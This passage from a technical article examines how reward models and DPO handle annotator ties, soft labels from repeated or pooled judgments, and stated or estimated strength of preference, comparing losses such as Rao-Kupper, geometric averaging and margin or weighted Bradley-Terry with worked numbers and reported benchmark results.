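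All of these ties came from automatic scores rather than from annotators, who might choose a tie because they are undecided, in a hurry or unfamiliar with the subject. The experiments therefore show how the losses work when a tie really means similar quality.

### Human ties and later results

Guo and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper loss on human votes from Chatbot Arena, training Mistral-7B on 20,000 pairs and measuring accuracy on another 1,500. Replacing pairs that had a clear preference with ties, up to the natural share of 17%, lowered DPO's accuracy from 77.5% to 76.3%. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the same change raised accuracy from 76.8% to 78.5%.

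That improvement used a threshold α of 0.1. At 0.5 the improvement was only 0.3 points, and at 0.8 the ties reduced accuracy. A threshold of 0.1 also describes the voters poorly, because it implies that they call two equally good responses a tie only 5% of the time. As with the flip rate in robust DPO, the value that works best for training doesn't measure how people answer.

Some of the method's advantage does not come from ties. On RewardBench, a test of how well models rank responses, it beat DPO by 2.6 points for Mistral when the training data contained no ties and by 3.3 points when 30% were ties. Without ties, the loss is the DPO loss with α subtracted from the margin.

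*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which studied the ratings that arenas give to whole models, seems to point the other way. Most rating systems move two models' ratings closer together after a tie. The study tested four such systems on three sets of votes, in which 30% to 40% of results were ties. Ignoring the ties when updating ratings improved predictions of later results, ties included, by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the system. Ties were about 35% more likely on very easy questions and on highly objective ones, but how close the models' ratings were hardly affected the chance of a tie.

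This finding is compatible with using ties in reward models. Two chatbots that both name the capital of France correctly may differ greatly in general ability, but their answers deserve equal rewards. However, the finding is evidence against using one tie threshold for every prompt. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from Arena votes. Rao-Kupper and Davidson models with a single tie parameter had errors above 10% on tie outcomes. Letting the parameter vary between pairs of chatbots cut the errors by a factor of about a hundred, although extra parameters always improve the fit somewhat.

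### What a tie button collects

People have several reasons for not naming a winner. *Indecision Modeling* separates cases where the difference is too small, where both options are too bad or too good to choose between, and where each option is better in some respect. The researchers fitted a model of each kind to the answers of 106 people who had chosen the coin at least once. The small-difference model fitted best for 27% of them. A model in which people hesitate when both patients are strong candidates fitted best for 21%, and a model of purely random answering fitted best for one person. Each fit used only 20 answers, so the individual results are uncertain, but small differences clearly did not explain everyone's indecision.

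A tie is sometimes more informative than a forced choice. The same researchers describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people have to choose, they overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would flip a coin if allowed. Likewise, an "about the same" option would let annotators report that a single spelling mistake is trivial, instead of choosing the correctly spelled version every time.

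But the tie loss pulls two responses' rewards together whatever the annotator's reason for answering "about the same". Suppose the annotator from the nursing example, who is undecided about careers, gives that answer both for A against B and for the improved A+ against B, but always prefers A+ to A. Treating both undecided answers as ties trains the model to rate A and A+ as each equal to B. With equal numbers of the three labels and ν = 3, the best Rao-Kupper fit gives A+ only a 67% chance of beating A, even though the annotator prefers A+ every time.

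Ties can do more damage when they come from a lack of knowledge. An annotator who can't tell which of two medical answers is correct may also choose "about the same", and the loss then trains the model to reward the correct and incorrect answers equally. If many annotators lack the same knowledge, collecting more labels will only reinforce the error.

Careless answers distort the learned margin about as much when annotators can answer "about the same" as when they can't. Suppose the true margin is 2 and annotators give 20% of their answers without reading the responses. If they choose "about the same" for all of those, training with the Rao-Kupper loss gives a margin of 1.45. If they don't have that option and pick at random, while their careful answers follow Bradley-Terry, the ordinary loss gives 1.42.

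More specific answer choices would help. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena's four choices, which separate "tie" from "both are bad". None of the four means "I can't tell", an answer that Christiano's team kept separate from ties and left out of training.

Another option is to ask every annotator who declares a tie which response they would pick if they had to. Liu and colleagues use this two-step procedure as a theoretical device, but it would also work as a check on real annotators. The check would need answers from several annotators who declared a tie on the same pair. If they find the responses equal, their picks should split about evenly. A split like the 71–29 estimated from the kidney survey would mean that they tended to prefer one response despite declaring a tie.

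## Soft labels from repeated judgments

Repeating a question can reveal a weak preference even when the annotator can't mark a tie. If an annotator picks A twice and B once, a developer can record 0.67 for A instead of 1. This number is a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1. Developers also take soft labels from the votes of several people or from a language model's probabilities. The reward model receives only the number, whatever its source.

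### How a share becomes a training target

Let m be the reward margin of A over B, s the soft label for A, and L(m) = −log σ(m) the usual loss. The cross-entropy loss for a soft label is

loss = sL(m) + (1 − s)L(−m)

Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes the margin m, A's reward minus B's, in proportion to s − σ(m), where s is the soft label for A. Training therefore settles where the predicted probability σ(m) equals s, at a margin of log[s/(1 − s)]. Label smoothing uses the same loss formula but gives every recorded winner the same target, whereas a soft label comes from the votes on that pair.

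On average, a single answer gives the same loss as a soft label. Suppose an annotator picks A with probability p, and let y be 1 if the answer is A and 0 if it is B. The loss for that answer is yL(m) + (1 − y)L(−m). Since y averages p, the loss averages pL(m) + (1 − p)L(−m), which is the loss for a soft label of p. The share of A among any number of answers also averages p, so repeating the question leaves the expected loss unchanged and only makes the label less noisy. The variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n for n answers, which at p = 0.8 is 0.16 for one answer and about 0.05 for three.

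Majority voting changes the margin the reward model learns. If response A wins 80% of single judgments, it wins about 90% of three-judgment majority votes, so a model trained on the majority labels learns a margin of 2.15 instead of 1.39.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on MultiPref, where four people judge each pair. They trained one Bradley-Terry model on majority labels and another on every label separately, which amounts to using soft labels. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the majority-label model gave the response it favoured a 66% chance on average, compared with 58% for the model trained on every label. But training on every label didn't make small margins useful for finding pairs that strongly divided annotators, and with both models they did slightly worse than chance.

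*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Training on soft labels from MultiPref gave lower accuracy than training on majority labels on RewardBench (71.7% against 75.9%) but higher accuracy on PPE-Preference (59.3% against 57.1%), where it also reduced the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.295 to 0.236. When the team trained language models against these reward models, the majority-label version soon led to worse responses as the language model learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

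### Three answers are a small sample

The standard error of a share s estimated from n independent answers is √[s(1 − s)/n]. For two votes out of three, this is √(0.67 × 0.33/3), or 0.27. The probability of getting exactly two votes for A in three answers is 37.5% if the annotator picks A half the time and 38.4% if they pick A 80% of the time, so this result barely helps distinguish the two cases. With the same share, reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 89 answers.

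Unanimous answers are even more misleading, because the formula gives a standard error of zero. A common fix is to use a uniform prior, which treats every true share from 0 to 1 as equally likely before any votes are collected. With k votes for A out of n, the estimate becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2), as if each response had received one extra vote.

| Votes for A | Raw share | Implied margin | Share with uniform prior | Implied margin |
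|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.92 | 2.40 |

The prior prevents infinite margins, but it is a form of label smoothing. With three answers per pair, it gives the same targets as smoothing at ε = 0.2, which turns a true share of 0.80 into 0.68 on average. A reward model that pools information across similar pairs would do better with the raw shares. The prior is more useful for a model that can memorize each pair.

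*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for squared error. Having only a few votes per pair adds a constant to the expected loss but doesn't change which model minimizes it. With a true share of 0.67 and three votes, the constant is 0.07, so even a perfect model would have an expected squared error of 0.07.

### Repeats or new pairs

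A developer who can afford 12,000 labels could label 12,000 pairs once or 4,000 pairs three times. Let V be the variance in what different pairs teach the model and W the variance from annotators' wavering. With n labels per pair, the variance of the average over all pairs is

(V + W/n)/(12,000/n) = (nV + W)/12,000

Repeating labels doesn't change the contribution of W, because having fewer pairs cancels the benefit of repetition, but it multiplies the contribution of V. It is therefore better to buy new pairs unless they cost much more to create than to label.

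*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) tested this choice on language tasks such as detecting offensive posts. With a total of 12,000 labels, labelling each item once always beat labelling a third as many items three times and taking the majority label. Average scores over three models were 81.5 against 80.4 for offensive posts, and 58.7 against 56.9 for judging whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks have an accepted right answer, and soft labels might have made better use of the repeats than majority labels did.

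They also labelled 10,000 items once, then collected two more labels for the 1,000 items whose labels looked most likely to be wrong. Choosing the items with the highest training loss gave 81.6 and 59.1 on the same tasks, slightly better than labelling everything once.

Rechecking only surprising labels can bias preference data. Suppose an annotator chooses A over B in 80% of answers, and the developer rechecks every label for B because it looks surprising, but no label for A. Collecting two more answers and taking a majority vote would keep only 36% of the B labels. The recorded share for A would rise from 80% to 93%, although the annotator's preference had not changed. Averaging the three answers instead would still raise it to 91%. Repeating a random subset of pairs avoids this problem and also measures how often people change their answers.

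More pairs don't always help either. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports almost no improvement from adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a smaller starting set, but steady improvement from adding curated ones. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that a limited labeling budget is best spent on pairs with small predicted margins. That study used a simulated annotator and assumed that every pair costs the same to label. Real annotators change their answers most often on close pairs, so single labels for those pairs would be noisier than the simulation suggests.

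### Geometric averaging

Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use soft labels in a different way. Their method replaces the winner's and loser's probabilities in the DPO loss with weighted geometric averages of the two, where A is the favoured response and s is its soft label:

winner: π(A)^s × π(B)^(1 − s)

loser: π(A)^(1 − s) × π(B)^s

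They make the same replacement in the starting model and ignore the constants that would make the averages proper probabilities. Taking logarithms and subtracting the loser from the winner leaves log π(A) with a coefficient of s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, and log π(B) with the opposite coefficient. The whole DPO margin m is therefore multiplied by 2s − 1, which gives

geometric loss = −log σ((2s − 1)m)

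Its push towards A has strength

(2s − 1) × [1 − σ((2s − 1)m)]

When s = 0.5, the factor 2s − 1 is zero, so the pair has no effect on training, whatever its margin. Fitting the soft label directly, which the paper calls conservative DPO, instead pulls the margin of an evenly split pair back to zero.

| Soft label for A | Either method, margin 0 | Direct fit, margin 2 | Geometric, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
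| 0.50 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.17 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.14 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The methods start out identical because every DPO margin is zero before training, but they diverge as the margin grows. For a soft label of 0.67, direct fitting stops widening the margin at 0.69, while the geometric loss keeps widening it for any soft label above 0.5. The geometric loss favors the response the majority chose, and the share of judgments for that response determines how much the pair counts.

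The number of votes per pair therefore affects the probability fitted with the geometric loss, even on average. Suppose A's true share is 0.80. With one vote per pair, every soft label is 0 or 1, the method reduces to plain DPO, and the fitted probability is 0.80. It rises to 0.98 with three votes per pair and to 1 with unlimited votes. Small samples also weaken the protection for ties, because three votes can't split evenly. A pair with a true share of 0.50 gets a third of the full weight three quarters of the time and the full weight otherwise.

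### What the geometric experiments found

The soft labels in these experiments came from AI feedback, not from repeated human answers. The researchers asked a large language model, PaLM 2-L, which of two responses was better and compared the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)". They did this with the responses in both orders and averaged the results. On one dataset, the model agreed with human judges 81.3% of the time.

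Most soft labels for the original response pairs in two of the three standard datasets were close to 0.5 or 1. To get more intermediate values, the team created new pairs by pairing preferred responses with ones from PaLM 2-L. They also built a dataset of about 60,000 pairs from Plasma Plan, a collection of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. They then trained a smaller model, PaLM 2-XS, and had PaLM 2-L compare the smaller model's responses with its own. The table shows how often the trained model won. For the last three rows, the team randomly reversed some labels, so a soft label of 0.8 for response A became 0.2.

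| Training data | DPO with binary labels | Direct fit to soft labels | Geometric loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic harmless | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, 10% flipped | 83.0% | 73.4% | 84.3% |
| Plasma Plan, 20% flipped | 81.5% | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| Plasma Plan, 30% flipped | 79.6% | 70.6% | 81.1% |

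The geometric loss scored highest in every row, but the results with flipped labels aren't evidence that it resists noise better than DPO. When 30% of the labels were flipped, its score fell by 4.4 points and DPO's fell by 3.6, so its lead shrank from 2.3 points to 1.5. The paper reports that the gains on clean data are statistically significant, though each result comes from a single training run.

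Direct fitting did much worse on Plasma Plan. Furuta and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing well, which they illustrate with a simulated choice among 100 actions. Direct fitting learned the preferences accurately, but the resulting policy still favoured a low-reward action that was common in the training data. DPO and the geometric loss favoured actions with higher rewards.

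Direct fitting may instead have moved the model too little. Its target margin is finite, so β determines how far the model can move. At a soft label of 0.80, the log-odds of A against B rise by 1.39/β. On Plasma Plan, the team used a β of 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for the geometric loss, after comparing several values for each. They reused DPO's value for direct fitting, but a smaller one would have let the model move further. In the simulation, too, scaling up the accurate rewards enough would have favoured the best action.

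In another test, more relevant to reward models, they used the trained models to predict which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. Direct fitting had the best average accuracy. DPO scored 94.0% on pairs like those in its training data, but only 61.6% when one of the plans came from GPT-4. Fitting the soft label directly therefore makes more sense for a developer who wants reliable scores than for one who wants better text from DPO.

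### Rewards with a spread

A Bradley-Terry model can represent a split vote only by bringing the rewards of the two responses closer together. Several newer models instead give each response a distribution of possible rewards, so a response can have a high average reward even if people disagree about it.

Fang and colleagues study a version in which each reward follows a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation d. The chance that A beats B is Φ[(r(A) − r(B))/√(d(A)² + d(B)²)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all these chances unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the disagreement.

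Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels for each response: whether its quality exceeds a low threshold, and whether it exceeds a high one. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response exceeds the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the rates are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. On MultiPref, the added labels raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. However, the labels came from another reward model or from language models, so they also added new information about quality. Both labels for each response came from a single score, so the learned spread may reflect how hard that score was to predict rather than how much people disagree.

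*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), from February 2026, uses ratings from 1 to 9. The language model reads a response, and its probabilities for the nine digits become the distribution of ratings. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

P(A beats B) = Σ P(A is rated i) × P(B is rated below i), summed over i from 1 to 9

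Training maximizes this probability for the recorded winner. The final reward is the average rating. Replacing this loss with the Bradley-Terry loss in the same 32-billion-parameter model reduced benchmark scores by 1.1% to 2.1%.

The paper argues that a distribution with several peaks can capture disagreement among annotators. But its model trains on binary preferences rather than vote shares, and the formula handles ties badly. If the model gives both responses a 5 with probability 1, neither can beat the other, so any label for the pair has an infinite loss. For a pair whose labels are evenly split, the loss is lowest when the responses never get the same rating, for example when B always gets 5 and A gets 4 or 6 with equal probability. The model would then show uncertainty about A even if every annotator found the responses equal.

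The spread of scores is also partly arbitrary. Suppose B always gets a 5 and A wins 80% of the time. A could get a 6 with probability 0.8 and a 4 otherwise, for an average of 5.6, or a 9 with probability 0.8 and a 1 otherwise, for an average of 7.4. Both match the 80% win rate exactly. Comparisons with other responses narrow the possibilities. The paper also adds labels of good, normal and bad to anchor the scale. Those labels reduced a measure of calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%, but the test compared ratings with quality labels rather than with how much people's opinions vary.

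### What 0.67 means under each reading

A soft label of 0.67 is the proportion of answers that favoured one response, and the training target it justifies depends on how the annotator produced those answers. The table applies the three models of an annotator with 68% retest agreement, assuming that A and B are equally likely beforehand to be the favourite.

| Annotator | Quantity to estimate | After two votes for A and one for B | After three votes for A |
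|---|---|---|---|
| Flip model | Chance that A is truly preferred | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Coin-toss model | Preference for A, with a tie as 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Consideration model | Share of occasions on which A wins | 0.68 | 0.79 |

In the flip model, each vote multiplies the odds of its response by four, and the vote for B cancels one of the votes for A. The 0.80 reflects the developer's uncertainty, which more votes would remove. In the coin-toss model, one changed answer proves that the pair is a tie. In the consideration model, the annotator's share for A is either 0.80 or 0.20, and more votes would bring the estimate closer to whichever is correct rather than to 1.

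Direct fitting suits the consideration model best, since under that model the share of answers is the preference itself. The geometric loss is closer to the noise reading, because it uses the minority's answers to reduce confidence in the majority's choice and not as something to learn. It also works better when people have no view or can't compare the responses, because it ignores an evenly split pair, while direct fitting pulls the rewards together. For real ties, ignoring the pair throws away useful information.

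### One person who wavers or three who disagree

Suppose one annotator answers the nursing question three times and picks the encouraging response twice. In a second case, three people answer it once each, and two of them pick that response. Both soft labels are 0.67. If the three people have firm views, each would give the same answer every time. If the single annotator's true probability of picking the encouraging response is 0.67, they would give the same answer twice in a row only 56% of the time.

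People with firm preferences often disagree with each other. Zhang and colleagues found opposing preferences in 39% of the MultiPref pairs. They linked most such disagreements, there and in a similar dataset, to matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, and attributed a minority to errors. For people with firm preferences, a better model would learn who prefers what, so it could give the encouraging response to the two who want it and the cautious one to the third. Knowing the user's identity doesn't help with the wavering annotator, who might be better served by one response that covers both the first steps and the lost income.

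Halpern's team propose a set of reward models for divided populations. For every pair, the share of models that favour A should match the share of annotators who do, so if two-thirds of annotators favour encouragement, two models out of three should too. They train the models one at a time, each on the errors left by the previous ones. On four datasets, combinations of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always sides with one response. That comparison leaves out that a single Bradley-Terry model can predict 67%. The stronger argument for several models is that each can be used to train its own consistent chatbot.

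The same method would wrongly represent the wavering annotator as two or three people with fixed opinions. Developers can't detect this mistake from the shares because, as Halpern and colleagues note, infinitely many mixtures of people produce the same shares once annotator identities are removed. Developers should therefore keep each answer with an anonymous annotator number and ask some people the same question twice.

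The two kinds of repetition also measure different things. *Users as Annotators* (2025) interprets the preference probability as the proportion of all people who prefer a response. A hundred answers from one person would show precisely how often that person prefers the response, but would give almost no information about this proportion. A random sample of a hundred people would estimate it well, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling their votes into one score is a choice about how to combine their interests. The score depends on who took part and how the loss weights their answers.

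### A share belongs to the question that produced it

More answers make a share more precise only for the wording the annotators saw. In the earlier example, A won 95% of the time under one wording and 65% under the other. Twenty answers to the first wording would typically give a soft label near 0.95 with a standard error of 0.05. The average over both wordings is 0.80, which is three standard errors lower. More answers to the first wording would shrink the standard error without moving the label closer to 0.80.

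AI feedback has the same limitation. Furuta and colleagues averaged over the order of the responses, but not over ways of asking. To label the helpful dataset, they asked for the most helpful and honest response, but to evaluate the trained models, they asked only which response was more helpful. The two questions could produce different shares for a pleasant but evasive response.

For a soft label to hold across several wordings, a developer has to divide the repeated questions among them and record which wording produced each answer. If the shares differ between wordings, the developer must also decide how much each wording should count, since the average of 0.80 weights both equally.

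## Margins and weights from strength of preference

Asking annotators the same question many times is expensive. They can instead say once how much better the winner is, for example by choosing between "slightly better" and "much better". When annotators haven't rated the strength of a preference, some developers estimate it with a model. In both cases the developer has to decide how a strong preference should affect training.

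### A required margin or a larger weight

One option puts the strength inside the logistic function. With m as the reward margin of the recorded winner, and k as the lead that the developer wants the winner to have, the loss is

margin loss = −log σ(m − k)

The other option leaves the logistic function alone and multiplies the plain loss by a weight w:

weighted loss = −w log σ(m)

Suppose an annotator marks A "much better" than B, the developer codes this as 3, and the reward model currently scores A 2 points above B. The plain loss is −log σ(2), or 0.13. Using the 3 as a margin changes the loss to −log σ(2 − 3), or 1.31. Using it as a weight instead multiplies the plain loss by 3, which gives 0.38.

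*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) offers a third option, which is to turn the strength into a soft label, σ(γ × strength), where γ sets the scale. With γ at 1, a strength of 3 gives a target of 95%, which the model reaches at a margin of 3. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes towards A as A's lead grows.

| A marked "much better", coded as 3 | Lead of 0 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 4 |
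|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Required margin of 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Weight of 3 | 1.50 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Soft label of 95% | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.03 |

The weighted loss widens the reward gap between the two responses most strongly at the start, and then its effect fades. The margin loss keeps widening the gap well past the required margin of 3, so that margin is only a minimum. Only the soft label ever narrows the gap. If a developer codes a weak preference such as "negligibly better" as a required margin of 0, the result is the plain loss, which keeps separating two nearly equal responses for as long as their labels agree.

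The losses also treat contradictory labels differently. Suppose 80% of repeated labels favour A, and all the labels, in either direction, are "much better". All the labels then have the same weight, so the weighted loss still fits an 80% probability that A is preferred. The margin loss, with a required margin of 3, raises A's fitted lead from 1.39 to 4.10, which corresponds to a probability of 98%. Weights change the fitted preference only when the two sides differ in strength. If the labels for A are "slightly better" (weight 1) and those for B are "much better" (weight 3), the fitted probability of A falls to 57%. If the strengths are swapped, it rises to 92%.

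### Stated strength in Llama and HelpSteer2

Meta used a required margin for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators picked a winner and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". The researchers tried two sets of required margins for the helpfulness reward model. The table gives that model's accuracy on held-out human choices.

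| Required margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain was about half a point overall and came mostly from the clearest pairs. The margins also pushed the reward scores into two clusters, high and low, and larger margins did this more strongly. The researchers warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this change.

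*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) keeps Meta's Llama 2 training objective but removes the margin term, because the improvements diminished as the data grew. The top row of the table suggests why. Even without strength ratings, the model's accuracy fell from 79.1% on the clearest pairs to near chance on the least clear ones. A reward model that can't predict which of two similar responses people will choose should learn to give them similar scores, so a large enough set of choices without strength ratings conveys much of the strength of preference.

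Strength ratings should then help most when data are scarce. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used only 6,766 training pairs, each with a strength from 1 to 3. It proposed the weighted loss, called scaled Bradley-Terry, and compared it with the plain and margin losses on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On RewardBench, the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the weighted loss scored 92.7%. When training started from a model that the team had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, the plain loss scored 92.7%, the margin loss 93.0% and the weighted loss 93.7%.

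The weights in that experiment reflect agreement between annotators as well as strength of preference. The team averaged the three most similar annotations of each pair and rounded the result, so a pair got a weight of 3 only if at least two annotators called the winner much better and the third called it better. Part of the gain may therefore come from giving more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. The advantage also disappeared when the team used the losses in DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, the three versions won 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% of the time, with margins of error of nearly three points.

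### Ten reward models vote on each pair

Most preference datasets contain no strength ratings. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimated them for Anthropic's helpful and harmless data in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders, and defined a pair's strength as the recorded winner's score minus the loser's, averaged over the ten models. A refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher than the alternative. Two clarifying questions about a running routine differed by 0.0027. In a pair about studying for a test, the recorded winner scored 5.86 lower than the loser.

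The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs. To check what this meant, the team had GPT-4 label the held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. Reversing those 500 labels would have raised agreement on them to 83.6%. But 500 pairs are only about 3% of the held-out data, and reversing a tenth of the labels would include many pairs with averages closer to zero.

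The team nevertheless considered most labels in the lowest tenth wrong and reversed them. They then trained separate reward models on each tenth of the data, with and without different remedies. For soft labels they used ordinary label smoothing, and for the adaptive margin they used the ensemble's estimate of preference strength. The following comparison is based on the paper's training curves.

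| Pairs, by estimated strength | Labels unchanged | Flipping | Soft labels | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% ("incorrect") | Below chance | Clear gain | Further gain after flipping | Further gain after flipping, largest with soft labels |
| 30–40% band ("ambiguous") | About chance | Not reported | Almost none | Slight gain |
| Highest 10% ("strong") | Good, but overfits | Not reported | Large gain | Small gain alone, larger with soft labels |

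Smoothing helped most on the clearest pairs. On these pairs the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose, which suggests that the model was learning superficial patterns. Smoothing limits how strongly the model can fit such patterns, so the gain is evidence about overfitting and only weak evidence about errors in the labels. The printed formula places the margin outside the logarithm, where it is a constant and cannot affect training. This is probably a misprint, because the surrounding text describes a margin like the one in Llama 2.

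On the full dataset, the plain and margin-only models predicted the original human labels better than the models trained with flipped or smoothed labels, but the flipped and smoothed versions performed better and more steadily on GPT-4's labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the plain model had fitted the noise in the human labels. That follows if GPT-4's labels are closer than the recorded ones to what the annotators wanted. If some annotators have tastes that GPT-4 doesn't share, the same result would mean that flipping removed those tastes from the training labels.

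With GPT-4 as the judge, training language models against any of the four modified reward models clearly improved their responses to harmful requests, where people mostly agree on the right answer, but improved their responses to ordinary requests for help less.

### Whether estimated strength adds to the labels

A negative strength means only that the ensemble disagrees with the pair's label, so the 25% is the ensemble's ordinary error rate on its training data. If every pair had a true 75–25 preference, a perfect reward model would disagree with a quarter of the labels even though no annotator had made a mistake. Flipping those labels would make every 75% preference look like a 100% preference.

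The size of the disagreement is more informative. If the rewards are well calibrated, a recorded winner whose reward is 5.86 below the loser's had about a 1 in 350 chance of being chosen. The annotator may have chosen it by mistake, or may have unusual tastes.

An ensemble can add information to a pair's own label because it has learned from other pairs and from the text its base model was trained on. The estimated strength repeats the label if the models memorize each pair, but reflects how people usually judge similar responses if they generalize. It can then expose a slip by someone who normally agrees with the majority, though it doesn't measure how strongly a particular annotator felt about the pair. In the nursing example, the one annotator in ten who always favours caution would get negative strengths every time, however firm the preference.

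Using ten models instead of one adds little, because all ten learn any bias in the labels they share, and averaging removes only the effect of the training order. A better design would train the ensemble only on the choices in a dataset such as HelpSteer2-Preference, which also records how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other. It would then check how well the ensemble's margins predict those strength ratings on held-out pairs.

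### Asking which preference is stronger

People who agree on the winner may still use "much better" differently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose a question without a scale. An annotator who prefers A to B and C to D says which of the two preferences is stronger. The lead in the weaker pair then becomes the required margin for the stronger one:

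loss = −log σ(m(stronger) − m(weaker))

If the leads are 2 and 1, the push on the stronger pair is 0.27, compared with 0.12 under plain DPO. Training treats the weaker pair's lead as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. To keep training stable, the method also limits that number to between 0 and 10 and calculates it from a slowly updated copy of the model.

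Only the stronger pair in each comparison updates the model, so the choice of comparisons determines how much weight each pair gets. With random sampling, the researchers drew twice as many comparisons as there were pairs, so each pair appeared in four on average. The strongest pair would be the stronger one in all four, a middling pair in two and the weakest pair in none. With iterative sampling, each pair appeared twice as the stronger one, so weak preferences counted as much as strong ones.

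No people answered these questions in the experiments. The main experiment took the strengths of preference from scores that language models had given the responses in UltraFeedback. The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, with win rates against plain DPO judged by a larger reward model.

| Training | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
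| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5% | – |
| Required margin of 1 for every pair | 71.2% | 75.8% | 54.9% |
| Score gap as required margin | 71.9% | 77.5% | 61.3% |
| Score gap as weight | 72.1% | 77.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 78.9% | 62.4% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |

Iterative sampling ranked weak pairs much better but strong pairs worse, and its responses were worse than those from random sampling. With 5,000 pairs and GPT-4.1-mini comparing the preferences, random sampling won 62.2% of the time, while using score gaps as margins won 56.9% of the time.

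Whether margins or weights do better depends on how long the models train. Margins score higher in the table, the reverse of the HelpSteer2 result. But the new method used twice as many examples as the others, so the researchers gave the others a second pass over the data. The win rate then fell to 56.1% with score gaps as margins and rose to 59.5% with score gaps as weights. A margin of 1 for every pair, which contains no information about strength of preference, reached 57.6%. Much of the difference between these losses may therefore come from how fast and how far they move the model.

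A test with unreliable strength labels supports the same conclusion. Chittepu and colleagues added noise in increasing steps, reversing comparisons between preferences of similar strength more often than comparisons between preferences of very different strength. UltraFeedback scores run from 1 to 10, so two score gaps can differ by at most 9. At the highest noise level, even a comparison with that difference would keep its correct label only 64% of the time, and most others would be labeled almost at random. Yet the win rate with random sampling was 59% at that level, up from 56% at the lowest. The researchers describe this as robustness, and it also suggests that the method needs little correct information about strength to beat plain DPO. Correct labels probably help somewhat, since reversing comparisons uniformly at random lowered the win rate.

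### Margins from the model's current scores

Sun and colleagues set dynamic target margins without strength labels, basing each pair's required margin on how far the model currently scores the winner above the loser. Raising the required margin adds little to the loss when this lead is large and more when it is small, so the method assigns larger margins to pairs with larger leads. A penalty on unequal margins keeps them within a moderate range.

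Cutting the required margin from 1 to 0.5 on a pair with no lead reduces the push from 0.73 to 0.62. Raising the margin from 1 to 1.5 on a pair with a lead of 3 increases the push from 0.12 to 0.18. The paper describes these adjustments as label smoothing that adapts to each pair. The comparison is only partly right, because a lower margin weakens the push on a doubtful pair but doesn't stop the lead from growing, whereas smoothing eventually does. The paper's formula for the equivalent smoothing level also turns negative when the margin is lowered on a pair that the model already ranks correctly.

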